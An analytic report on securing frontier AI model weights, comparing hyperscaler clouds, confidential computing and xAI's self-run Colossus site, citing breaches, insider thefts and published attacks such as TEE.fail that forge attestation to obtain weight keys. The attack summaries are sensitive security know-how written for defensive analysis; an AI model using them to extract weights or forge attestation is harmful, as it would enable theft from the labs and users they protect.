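AWS has since added to the system. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2025 feature that lets customers verify the software on their rented machines before releasing sensitive material, and contract terms that restrict AWS's own operators. The newest addition is a component with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that customers sharing a server can't read each other's data. This is impressive engineering, but a lab with a whole cluster to itself has little need for it. Wilson, who works for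 Amazon, still cites NCC Group's 2023 review as the outside check on the system's security claims.

### What a lab could copy

| Protection | What a lab can buy | What it must hire for | What depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up checks | Servers with security chips | Approving firmware and removing failed machines | Designing its own chips and boards |
| No human logins | Basic access-control software | Writing safe tools; a second approver at all hours | Long experience of rare failures |
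| Entry and racks | Locks, scanners, cameras, sensors | Guards and alarm staff | Spare machines to take over after an alarm |
| Drive destruction | Tags and shredders | Independent checks | Very little |
| Attack testing | Outside testers | A permanent red team | Constant practice against real attacks |
| Threat intelligence | Subscriptions | Analysts | Traces from attacks on other customers |
| Secret work | Suitable buildings | Cleared staff | Very little, but it needs a government sponsor |

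The last column is shorter than one would expect from the case for hyperscalers. A lab also doesn't need everything in it, because much of a hyperscaler's effort goes into separating customers who don't trust one another, and a single-tenant site doesn't have that problem.

A lab can use Nitro in its own facility through Outposts, a product in which AWS installs Nitro hardware at a customer's site. The lab would control physical access but still depend on AWS for the firmware. AWS describes Outposts as a way to run ordinary services such as computing, storage and databases locally, which is very different from running a training cluster with hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

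A lab is most likely to fall short in the middle column, because the tools and habits in it take years to develop. To have them ready for a campus opening in 2028, a lab would have to start well before the first servers arrive. Until they work, its engineers would have to log in directly to do some repairs, during the period when a new site needs the most repairs.

### Where hyperscalers have failed

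The case so far rests on what the companies have designed, but their record includes two serious intrusions at Microsoft, a Microsoft support arrangement that alarmed the US Defense Department, and a theft by an engineer at Google.

#### The stolen key, 2023

In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, broke into email accounts on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Uren (2024) reports that the victims included senior American and British officials. CRN's *Microsoft’s ‘Inadequate’ Security Behind Cloud Email Breach* names the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China among them.

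The hackers had stolen a signing key. When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass whose signature other machines check. Anyone with the signing key can make valid tokens without knowing a password. The hackers could get into virtually any Exchange Online account in the world, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*.

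The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Microsoft had not noticed the theft of the key until a customer alerted the company.

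The hackers took email, not model weights, and a dedicated cluster would not have been directly exposed. But the case matters a great deal for how a lab should use a hyperscaler, because cloud storage and computing also depend on tokens. A dedicated cluster still uses the host's login system, so someone who could forge a token for a lab's storage administrator could download a checkpoint from it as easily as from a shared cluster. A lab could limit the damage by keeping its encryption keys somewhere that login system can't reach, so that the thief would get only an encrypted file.

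#### The forgotten test account, 2024

In January 2024, Microsoft discovered that Russian state hackers had been in its corporate systems since late November (Microsoft, 2024). They had got into an old test account by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft* reports that the account didn't require a second proof of identity at login. From there the hackers took over an old test application with far more access than it needed. Bajak (2024) reported that they read the email of Microsoft's leaders and its legal and security staff.

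Microsoft's March follow-up, *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024), added that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code and internal systems. Microsoft had found no evidence that they got into the systems it hosts for customers.

The attack thus did not directly expose a lab's weights in a dedicated cluster. But the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, so a lab that emailed a credential to its host could have lost it this way. The case also weakens the argument that hyperscalers have better security skills. The hackers got in through an old account that Microsoft had left unprotected, a weakness that any competent security team knows how to fix. A company with decades of old systems has many places where this can happen. A lab's new site would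 start with none, but it would soon accumulate some.

#### Engineers in China and their escorts, 2025

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the rules barred foreigners from handling the data directly, Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands. Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

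ProPublica described a risk, not a known theft, and the systems held sensitive but unclassified information. Still, of the four cases, this one is closest to the danger for weights because it involved the people who administer a customer's machines. A dedicated cluster would offer no protection against this risk if the host ran it the same way. An approval step works only if the approver understands the request, which is also true of Google's second-person rule. The case also shows that government accreditation can miss a weakness for years. A lab renting a cluster should ask where its host's remote administrators work and who checks their commands, which few customers would have thought to do before 2025.

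#### The Google engineer, convicted in 2026

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he copied confidential information into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Ding did this for about a year while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

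Ding took documents and no weights. Google's server safeguards were largely irrelevant because he worked on his laptop with information his job allowed him to read. Weights would have been harder to take this way because of their size. But to run a large cluster at a host, a lab has to tell the host a good deal about the network and hardware it needs, and one of the host's engineers could steal that information in a few pages. If the lab moved to its own site, fewer people would have access to those documents, but its own engineers could still do what Ding did.

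No one read a customer's data from the memory of a running server in any of these four cases. That fits Amazon's and Google's claim that their servers are well defended, although this kind of theft might also be the hardest to notice. Both intrusions and the use of escorts involved Microsoft, while the technical controls described above are Amazon's and Google's. A lab might therefore lose less protection by moving its weights out of Microsoft's cloud than out of Amazon's or Google's, and Anthropic uses all three.

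### More attacks and more disclosure

Defenders of the hyperscalers can reply that these companies have more public security failures because more people attack them and because they have to report what happens. Microsoft holds the email of governments and large companies, which attracts spies who have no interest in AI. Microsoft reported that some parts of the Russian campaign, such as password spraying, grew in February 2024 to as much as ten times their January volume.

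A count of known breaches is therefore a poor measure of skill. As an invented example, suppose a hyperscaler faces 10,000 serious attempts in a year and two succeed, while a lab faces 50 and none succeeds. The lab's record looks better, but the lab could be much worse at stopping attacks. If each attempt on it had a 6% chance of success, 300 times the hyperscaler's failure rate of 0.02%, it would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 50.

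However, the lab cares about the chance of losing its weights, not its host's success rate. If a host attracts more attacks, some may harm customers who were never the target. The 2023 hackers wanted officials' email, but their key would also have opened other customers' mailboxes. A lab on its own site avoids harm from attacks aimed at a host's other customers. It still faces attackers who want model weights, and they will target the weights wherever they are stored.

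The point about disclosure is partly right. Hyperscalers disclose a lot, but customers can't rely on their first account of an incident. Microsoft told the public about the 2024 intrusion a week after finding it, and its March update reported more damage than the first statement. But CPO Magazine notes that Microsoft had initially said the hackers took no source code, which proved premature. ITPro's account of the 2023 case also mentions misleading communication by Microsoft.

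Outsiders also help detect and investigate breaches, and a lab would lose some of that help on its own site. A customer uncovered the 2023 intrusion, and the government investigated it because officials were among the victims. If a lab is both the operator and the only tenant, no separate customer has logs that might reveal an intrusion. If the lab's security team misses a theft, probably nobody else will find it until the stolen model turns up somewhere. A lab could partly make up for this by hiring outside reviewers, as AWS did, and letting them test the running machines and physical access controls, which NCC Group's review did not cover.

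## The case for making the operator's honesty matter less

A lab has to trust whoever runs the machines, both at its own site and at a hyperscaler's. Supporters of a third position want hardware that hides the weights from its operator, so that it would matter much less whether the operator was the lab, Amazon or a competitor.

The most detailed public design is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic. The paper assumes that the attacker, like a dishonest system operator, controls everything outside a protected part of the server, including the operating system, the network and the storage.

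Computing on encrypted data isn't yet practical for large models, so the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing confines decryption to a protected environment. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

In the paper's design, a server receives the weights in five steps.

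1. The lab encrypts the finished weights and uploads them to the host's storage. The host can copy the file but can't read it.
2. The host starts a small program, the loader, inside the protected environment. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The loader sends the lab's key service an attestation report, signed by the hardware, that contains the fingerprint. The report also includes a temporary public key, which lets the key service encrypt a reply that only this loader can open.
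4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the software the lab has approved. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and runs the model. Answers leave the environment, but the weights don't.

The loader can reach the outside world only through the host, so the host carries all these messages, but it can't read the one that contains the key. Inspecting the loader also reveals nothing useful, because it holds no secrets of its own. For an especially dangerous model, the lab could keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights, which would leave a thief few chances to request the key.

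### What current chips can do

The paper describes two ways to move the weights from the main processor to the accelerator. An accelerator with its own protected environment can receive them encrypted. Otherwise they travel unencrypted, and the lab relies on the rest of the server to block anyone else's access to that path. The paper acknowledges that the second method isn't completely secure.

Anthropic was working on a version of the second method. In its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), the loader runs in a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the inference software can change often without putting the weights at risk. But the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator wasn't well established. Anthropic would therefore rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the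 software that separates virtual machines, the two things a dishonest host could most easily exploit.

Anthropic called this early research. A year later, *OpenPcc* (2026) described the paper as a high-level overview with no implementation others could deploy. Anthropic may have built more than it has published.

Nvidia's chips have the best-documented support for confidential computing. Nertney (2023) introduced it for the H100 in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, and companies now sell services based on such hardware. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one that runs models in a protected virtual machine and has a separate Intel service check the attestation. According to Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, eight chips of the H100's generation can share one protected virtual machine. Data travels between them across the board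 unencrypted. The host's software can't reach those connections, but someone could tap them with a physical device, and Nvidia doesn't claim to prevent that.

There is less evidence for Google's and Amazon's own accelerators. The H100 is the only accelerator the paper names as having built-in support, and Anthropic urged other chip designers in its post to add it. This suggests that Google's and Amazon's chips lacked full support in mid-2025, though neither document says so. Amazon's Trainium servers rely on Nitro, whose firmware Amazon writes. *OpenPcc* points out that outsiders can't inspect the code of Google's confidential AI service, Private AI Compute. These gaps matter for Anthropic because it uses both companies' chips.

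Customers may push the labs to close these gaps. The same hardware that hides weights from the host can hide a user's questions from the lab, and businesses will pay for that privacy. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027. It describes this as an important step toward SL5, because anyone stealing the weights would have to break the same protections that guard users' questions.

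### Why training is harder to protect

The paper leaves out training and the connections between accelerators, which are the hardest parts to protect. To hide a training run from the operator, the lab would have to encrypt every connection among thousands of chips and attest every machine, including replacements, which is much harder than protecting eight chips on one board.

Confidential computing also hinders research. Engineers need debugging and performance tools to find out why a run is slow or producing nonsense, and the hardware disables these tools. The key service releases keys only to software the lab has approved in advance, but researchers may change their code several times a day. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of the technology records that Google announced protected H100 clusters for both training and inference in May 2025. These clusters make smaller confidential training runs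 possible, but the announcement doesn't show that the approach works for a frontier model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to protect weights before the lab encrypts them for release. The lab could train on well-defended but ordinary servers, then destroy every unencrypted copy. Or it could train inside a protected environment, so that even its own staff never had direct access to the weights. They suggest the second approach might suit models needing SL4 or SL5, but their paper doesn't explain how to build such an environment.

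For now, then, confidential computing mainly helps with finished models. Unreleased models still need a building and administrators that the lab can trust.

### Three cheap attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the main processors used for confidential computing. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the same weakness. The processors always encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way, so an attacker can learn from repetitions without breaking the encryption.

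In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's names for its protected environments, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. The costs come from KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and a summary in *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026).

| Attack | What it defeated | Cost of the device or setup |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros |
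| WireTap | SGX and its attestation, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with simple tools and second-hand parts, so money is no longer much of an obstacle.

TEE.fail matters most for model weights because it breaks the attestation check. The researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine that the attestation system rated fully up to date, and that key let them sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a different computer, while the work itself ran without protection. The failure would come at step four of the five above, when the key service would receive a convincing report and send the key to a machine that the thief could read.

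A dishonest host already stores the encrypted weights, so it needs only the key to steal them. It doesn't have to read them out of the accelerators, whose memory shares a package with the processor and has no slot for an interposer.

The chipmakers don't plan to fix this. Intel said its memory encryption was not meant to stop physical attacks like Battering RAM and WireTap, and declined to list them in the public catalog of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position for the newer attack. AMD plans no fixes either, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. A lab that leases affected servers for five years will therefore have the weakness throughout the lease.

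Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, require the protected environment to withstand physical attacks. Intel and AMD state that the environments their processors provide don't, so a lab that wants to reach SL4 with these processors has to prevent such attacks by controlling access to the building.

### Newer attacks that use only software

Some attacks don't require anyone to enter the building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one from May 2026 that uses only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it could forge reports much as the TEE.fail team did. A system administrator might be able to carry out the attack remotely, so guards and cameras wouldn't detect it.

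A month earlier, researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google published an attack that lets a dishonest cloud host infer data by watching how a protected program uses memory. Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent it by following the company's guidance on writing such programs. The attack is probably a greater danger to users' questions than to weights, because a model reads its weights in much the same order whatever their values. But Unmitigated Risk lists a similar attack from 2024, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by exploiting patterns in encrypted memory.

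Taking over the building would not stop software attacks if the host still administered the servers. The lab would have to take over that job too, or rely on the host to restrict its own administrators.

### Can guards make up for the weakness?

Companies that sell confidential computing reply that attackers can't get near the machines. Secret Labs, which runs such a service, called the TEE.fail attack "effectively impossible" in a data center, where cloud providers control and monitor access. *TEE Anchor* claims only that machines in guarded data centers are better protected against physical attacks.

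This is a good answer if the thief is an outsider, but the guards work for the facility operator, whose honesty was supposed to matter less. If SpaceX runs the building at Colossus 1, as seems likely, its guards can't be what protects Claude from SpaceX. The TEE.fail team draws the same conclusion in its advice: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the usual technical name for a protected environment.)

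#### A list of approved processors

A lab could set its key service to accept reports only from particular processors it knows are in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are already building such checks. Intel also lets server owners prove which machines they control. A dishonest host then couldn't attack a spare server in another building and use that server's key to obtain the weights.

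The lab has to compile the list itself, by sending staff to record each processor when it arrives, because a host that supplied the list could add a machine of its own. The list also doesn't help if someone tampers with an approved server. In another test, the TEE.fail team took an application's secret key from protected memory without forging a report.

#### Seals and cameras

To protect the approved servers, the lab could inspect them, seal them in tamper-evident enclosures, and connect sensors that make the key service withhold the key from any machine someone has opened. The sensors would also have to shut the machine down, because a running server already has the key. Broken parts would be a constant problem, because every repair would break a seal. The lab would need its own staff there to watch the technician, inspect the server and reseal it.

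Occasional inspections would not be enough. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15 minutes. Either way, an attacker could finish between weekly visits, so the lab would need cameras that it controlled and someone watching them.

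In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that even with its own cameras, Anthropic would have little ability to confirm where the servers were, whether the cameras covered all of them, or how the host routed its traffic. A list of approved processors would remove part of this objection, because a server in an unknown location could not obtain the key, and the lab's staff could check the rest by walking through the building.

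A lab that did all this would decide who could touch the machines, which is a large part of what makes a site self-controlled. It could do this in a building it rents, but it could hardly do it in the many ordinary cloud data centers where Claude also seems to run.

#### Better processors

A processor could instead encrypt the same data differently on each write to memory. Intel's earlier protected environment for personal computers worked this way and resisted these attacks, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues think that combining the stronger encryption with the larger capacity needs more research, so a lab can't count on having such processors in the campuses that open in 2028.

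Smaller improvements are already available. Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, although the TEE.fail attack also worked on these processors. Chipmakers may also fix problems they consider outside their responsibility, as AMD did with a different physical attack that new firmware could address. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the updates, which date from December 2025.

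### Who still has to be trusted

Even if nobody could break the hardware, the lab would still depend on the chipmaker, on whoever holds the keys and on its own programmers.

The chipmaker creates the secrets behind each attestation report and could produce a false one. This matters most when the chipmaker is also the host. A lab that runs its model on Google's chips in Google's data center would be relying on a report from a Google chip to check on Google. At Colossus, SpaceX operates the site but Nvidia makes the accelerators, so SpaceX could not forge a report without breaking the hardware or getting help from a chipmaker. Confidential computing is therefore more useful at a neocloud or a competitor's site than in the cloud of a company that designs its own chips.

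Outsiders also have limited means of checking the chipmakers' work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how Nvidia's system works from scattered, incomplete information. Only one component was open source, and the researchers could only speculate about some of the others. They reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia. Even if a chip's design is sound, someone can add something to the chip on its way to the data center.

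The keys must be stored where the host can't reach them. A hyperscaler's own key service is the most convenient option, but the hyperscaler could bypass the lab's rules. A thief who took over the lab's administrator account could also rewrite those rules and decrypt the weights without using a protected server. Running the key service on the lab's own machine avoids both problems, but it is difficult to build the service securely and make sure it checks reports correctly. For SL4 and SL5, the keys must stay inside a protected environment, so the key service must be built there too.

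A key service needs only a few machines, so a lab that rented all its large data centers could still own one small, heavily guarded room for its keys. That room would need far fewer guards and technicians than a campus.

The loader is the one program that handles the decrypted weights, so a hidden instruction in its code could send them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to read the source code, and suggest that each party compile it separately and compare the results, which would reveal whether someone had tampered with the finished program. Old versions are also a risk, because if the lab finds a flaw in a loader but forgets to withdraw its approval, an attacker can run the flawed version and the key service will send it the key.

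The person at the lab who approves new loaders could therefore steal the weights from any site that has the encrypted file, whoever runs the building. The lab should require several people to approve each new loader, and none of them should be able to change the key service's rules alone.

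## xAI's Colossus as a test of in-house operation

xAI is the only one of the three labs that has run its main cluster itself from the start, so Colossus is the nearest thing to a test of whether a lab protects its weights better in its own building. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights from the site. But little is publicly known about its defenses, and most of the evidence people cite against xAI concerns other things, such as leaked access keys and unauthorized changes to its chatbot, Grok.

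Only some of that evidence concerns the site itself. An intruder reaching the servers in Memphis would be a failure of the site, but an employee posting an access key online is a failure of the company, and it would be the same failure with rented servers. If xAI doesn't describe its guards, they may still be excellent, but outsiders have no reason to assume so.

xAI doesn't keep all its work in its own buildings either. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus dated June 3, the company told investors that its AI business rents part of its computing from outside cloud providers, under multi-year contracts it can't cancel. If copies of Grok run on those machines, its weights are exposed to other companies' staff as well as SpaceX's own.

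### What outsiders have seen in Memphis

The clearest public view of the inside of Colossus comes from a video sponsored by the server maker Supermicro. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the hardware site ServeTheHome filmed it when the cluster had about 100,000 chips, after months of coordination to get permission. xAI let the crew show only the part built with Supermicro servers. Musk and his team reviewed the footage in advance, and the makers blurred some details at xAI's request.

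These precautions are sensible because a picture of a machine room can reveal its layout and equipment, but they are weak evidence of how well xAI protects its weights. A company would blur the same details to hide its design from competitors, and a strict camera rule doesn't show how closely anyone watches the technicians.

SpaceX has since let in other visitors, including financial analysts it hosted at Colossus on April 23, 2026, ahead of its share sale, Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters report. Escorts and a fixed route can make such a tour safe. But less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole site, so a similar tour today would take SpaceX's guests past machines running a competitor's models.

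Most public accounts of physical security concern the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies Colossus 2 from across the state line. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes a tall fence covered in fabric that blocks the view from the road. Krystal Polk, whose house faces the plant, says company representatives have repeatedly stopped her family members to ask what they were doing, especially when she had invited reporters or campaigners onto her lawn. She and her children now carry tax records to prove the land is theirs.

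Her account suggests that somebody is watching the perimeter, though not always with good judgment about whom to stop. This has little bearing on theft, because an intruder at the power plant could halt a training run by sabotaging the turbines but could not copy a model from there. The security of the weights depends on how SpaceX vets and supervises the people who work inside the data halls.

More has come out about the network, mainly because its suppliers have promoted it. The first 100,000 chips stood in four halls of about 25,000 each. Every server connected to two networks, one for the constant traffic between chips during training and another for storage and everything else. The separation may help security, since an intruder on the storage network isn't automatically on the training network. But speed alone would explain the design, because training needs a network free of other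 traffic. The published descriptions focus on performance and don't cover who administers the two networks, how much data can leave the building, or whether traffic between servers is encrypted, all of which matter for assessing how well the weights are protected.

### What xAI promises about weights

xAI's official statements about security are in its risk framework, which it has rewritten twice since August 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, put information security among several ways of dealing with "operational and societal risks", next to public transparency and outside review.

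In the August version, xAI also said its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. xAI (2025) repeated the claim in the December version, which it presented as complying with a new California law. That level of protection resembles RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and industrial spies, although xAI did not claim to meet RAND's list of measures.

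The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 no longer includes the claim. Instead, xAI (2026) promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its protections are designed to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups, and to review it at least once a year. The term comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which xAI cites elsewhere in the document.

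So xAI now names more dangerous attackers but no longer states that its defenses would stop any of them. This doesn't show that its security got worse. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and a listed company has good reason to avoid an unqualified assurance that shareholders could later hold against it. But a theft could have proved the earlier claim false, and the goal that replaced it is much harder to test.

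The security measures changed less. The December and June versions both list encryption of the weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorized transfers. In June xAI added that it had based its standards on NIST 800-171, requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support those standards. In these evaluations, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

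The references to outside standards are the most useful addition because NIST's requirements include physical protection and staff screening, and because an auditor has reviewed some of xAI's systems. But a company can base its standards on NIST's without meeting every requirement, and a SOC 2 report covers only the systems the company chooses to include. xAI doesn't state whether Colossus was among them. NIST's supplement, 800-172, adds stronger protections against advanced attackers such as state hacking groups. xAI names state-sponsored attackers in its security section but cites only the basic standard.

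That section also leaves out data centers, guards, contractors and the customers who now rent SpaceX's machines. It covers xAI's own models, so Anthropic can't rely on it to protect Claude and would need its own terms in the contract.

#### What SpaceX told investors

The prospectus is more candid in tone, as prospectuses usually are. SpaceX lists model weights and source code among the assets a cyberattack could compromise. It says that states, criminal networks and corporate spies attack its systems and its suppliers' systems, and sometimes get in. It also warns that employees could steal trade secrets. None of this proves that anyone has broken into Colossus. SpaceX also runs rockets, satellites and a social network, and its lawyers have good reason to list every risk because investors can sue over omitted ones.

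SpaceX said in its filing that it had to introduce "controls and procedures appropriate for a larger organization" after taking over xAI, and that many steps in this integration were "not yet complete" as of June. This may refer largely to accounting and management. Still, xAI had been running Colossus for about 21 months by then, and SpaceX considered the AI business to be at a "relatively early stage" of maturity. In the same part of the filing, SpaceX also names cybersecurity among the things that renting out computing could complicate.

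About a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue came from US federal agencies, and some of its contracts require cleared buildings and cleared staff. So, unlike most labs, it already employs people who know how to run the kind of facility the draft SL5 standard describes. It is not publicly known whether any of them work on Colossus.

The same government work makes SpaceX a more attractive target. The company warns investors that foreign adversaries may target its facilities because they see it as close to the American military. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told a court in 2026 that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. That statement could give foreign spy agencies another reason to target Grok.

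### The company's wider record

#### Leaked access keys

In 2025 an xAI employee published a private access key on GitHub, where Philippe Caturegli, a researcher outside xAI, discovered it. Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private and unreleased models, including some tuned on sensitive data from Musk's other companies.

A second key appeared on GitHub that July. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Marko Elez, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting office that Musk had led, accidentally published it in a piece of code. It let anyone use more than four dozen of xAI's models. Krebs on Security identifies Elez only as a government employee, although people often attribute both leaks to xAI's staff. If he did not work for xAI, someone outside the company had a key to dozens of its models. The code was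 removed soon after a security firm warned Elez, but CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reports that the key still worked the next day.

Neither key gave access to the weights. Each let its holder send questions to a model and read the answers, as paying customers do. The danger was that the keys opened unreleased models, which a competitor could have studied or imitated by training another model on their answers. xAI writes in its framework that copying a model's reasoning this way is highly effective and takes far less computing than training the original.

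Both leaks were failures of the company rather than its data center, since the keys would have worked just as well if Grok had been running in Oracle's or Microsoft's cloud. But the slow response in July is relevant to Colossus, because a lab that runs its own site must also cancel stolen administrator passwords itself. An intruder could do much more harm with a day's access to a management network than with the same time on a chatbot.

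#### Unauthorized changes to Grok

xAI said that someone at the company changed Grok's system prompt without permission twice in 2025. The February change instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said an unauthorized change had violated its policies and bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

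These incidents are better evidence about Colossus than the leaked keys, because they involve a control that a secure site also needs. Google requires a second employee to approve risky actions on its servers. In February xAI learned that one person could change a live product alone, and three months later somebody did it again. Permission to edit a chatbot's instructions does not include permission to copy its weights, and xAI may have guarded the weights far more strictly from the beginning. But a rule that staff can get around protects neither, and a lab that operates its own systems has no other company's rules to fall back on.

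#### A lawsuit and exposed chats

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI's allegations don't establish what he did. If they are true, the case resembles Linwei Ding's theft of documents from Google, which Google's well-protected data centers did not prevent.

The same month, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed several hundred thousand Grok conversations. When users pressed a button to share a chat, xAI created a web page for it that search engines could find. This was a privacy failure in the product and did not involve the model weights. OpenAI, which was running on rented machines, had just withdrawn a feature that exposed shared ChatGPT conversations in a similar way.

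#### Events of 2026

xAI's most serious public problem of 2026 was Grok's output. Satter and colleagues report that several agencies were investigating sexually abusive imagery that Grok had created, and that SpaceX warned investors it could lose access to some markets as a result. This counts against xAI's judgment about what to release, but it has no clear bearing on whether a thief could get into its servers.

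The head of Memphis's public utility told the city council that xAI had restructured and had an entirely new engineering team, Scientific American reports. He was explaining why work on a water recycling plant had stopped, so the change may not have affected the people who run the servers. If it did, xAI had to cancel the access of everyone who left and train replacements who didn't know the site's history. The people who left would also know the site's weak points. SpaceX lists leadership turnover and staff departures among the risks to its AI business.

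### Ratings that don't inspect the site

Independent assessments of xAI grade its policies and conduct, and none of the well-known ones involves a visit to its Memphis data center. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the written frameworks of twelve companies, including xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of the common elements is model weight security, which METR defines as measures to prevent unauthorized access. The paper does not grade how well the companies' measures work.

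xAI received a D overall in the summer 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Reviewers assessed companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A company's data center security could be much better or worse than its grades in these areas. The low grade is a reason to ask xAI harder questions, but it can't replace an audit of the data center.

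### Did building in 122 days cost any security?

Musk has said that advisers told xAI a new data center could take up to two years. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in about four months by converting an old factory, then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

Speed could have weakened security in several ways. The building was designed as an appliance factory, so xAI had to fit entrances, loading areas and cable routes around the existing layout. A rushed project brings in many contractors at once, with less time to vet them. Engineers under pressure also set up temporary accounts and network links, and may forget to remove them.

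Inspecting the servers need not have been an obstacle. The second 100,000 chips came to about 12,500 servers at eight chips each, or 136 a day over 92 days. If an automated check of each server's firmware took 15 minutes of a technician's time, the checks would take 34 hours of work a day, which five people could do in eight-hour shifts. Opening each machine and examining it for four hours would take 68 people. These inspection times are invented, but they show that a fast schedule leaves time for basic checks, while thorough ones would require many more staff.

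The best-documented shortcut at the Memphis sites concerns electricity. When xAI sought a permit for 15 permanent gas turbines at Colossus 1 in 2025, environmental lawyers flew over the site and counted 35 turbines running. For Colossus 2, xAI had installed 27 temporary turbines in Mississippi by January 2026, and state regulators counted 69 in July. The civil rights organization NAACP has sued, arguing that the turbines together form a power plant that needs a permit. Mississippi had allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without a permit, and a local official told Scientific American that xAI had done nothing illegal. SpaceXAI didn't answer the magazine's repeated requests for comment.

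The turbines show that xAI was willing to start work before the permit process had caught up, but they are weak evidence of how it treated security. The pollution harms the neighbors, whereas xAI would suffer most of the harm from losing its own weights, so it had a much stronger reason to be careful with them. Outsiders could also count the turbines from the air, but they couldn't see from there whether xAI checked its firmware.

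Records from the time of construction could settle the question.

| Record | Sign that speed cost security | Sign that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates of entry controls and logs | xAI loaded weights before they worked | Both worked before any weights arrived |
| Firmware checks | Missing, or dated after first use | One for every server, before first use |
| Contractors' badges and accounts | Still active months after the work ended | Canceled as each crew finished |
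| List of temporary exceptions | Many still open, or no list at all | Each with an owner and a closing date |
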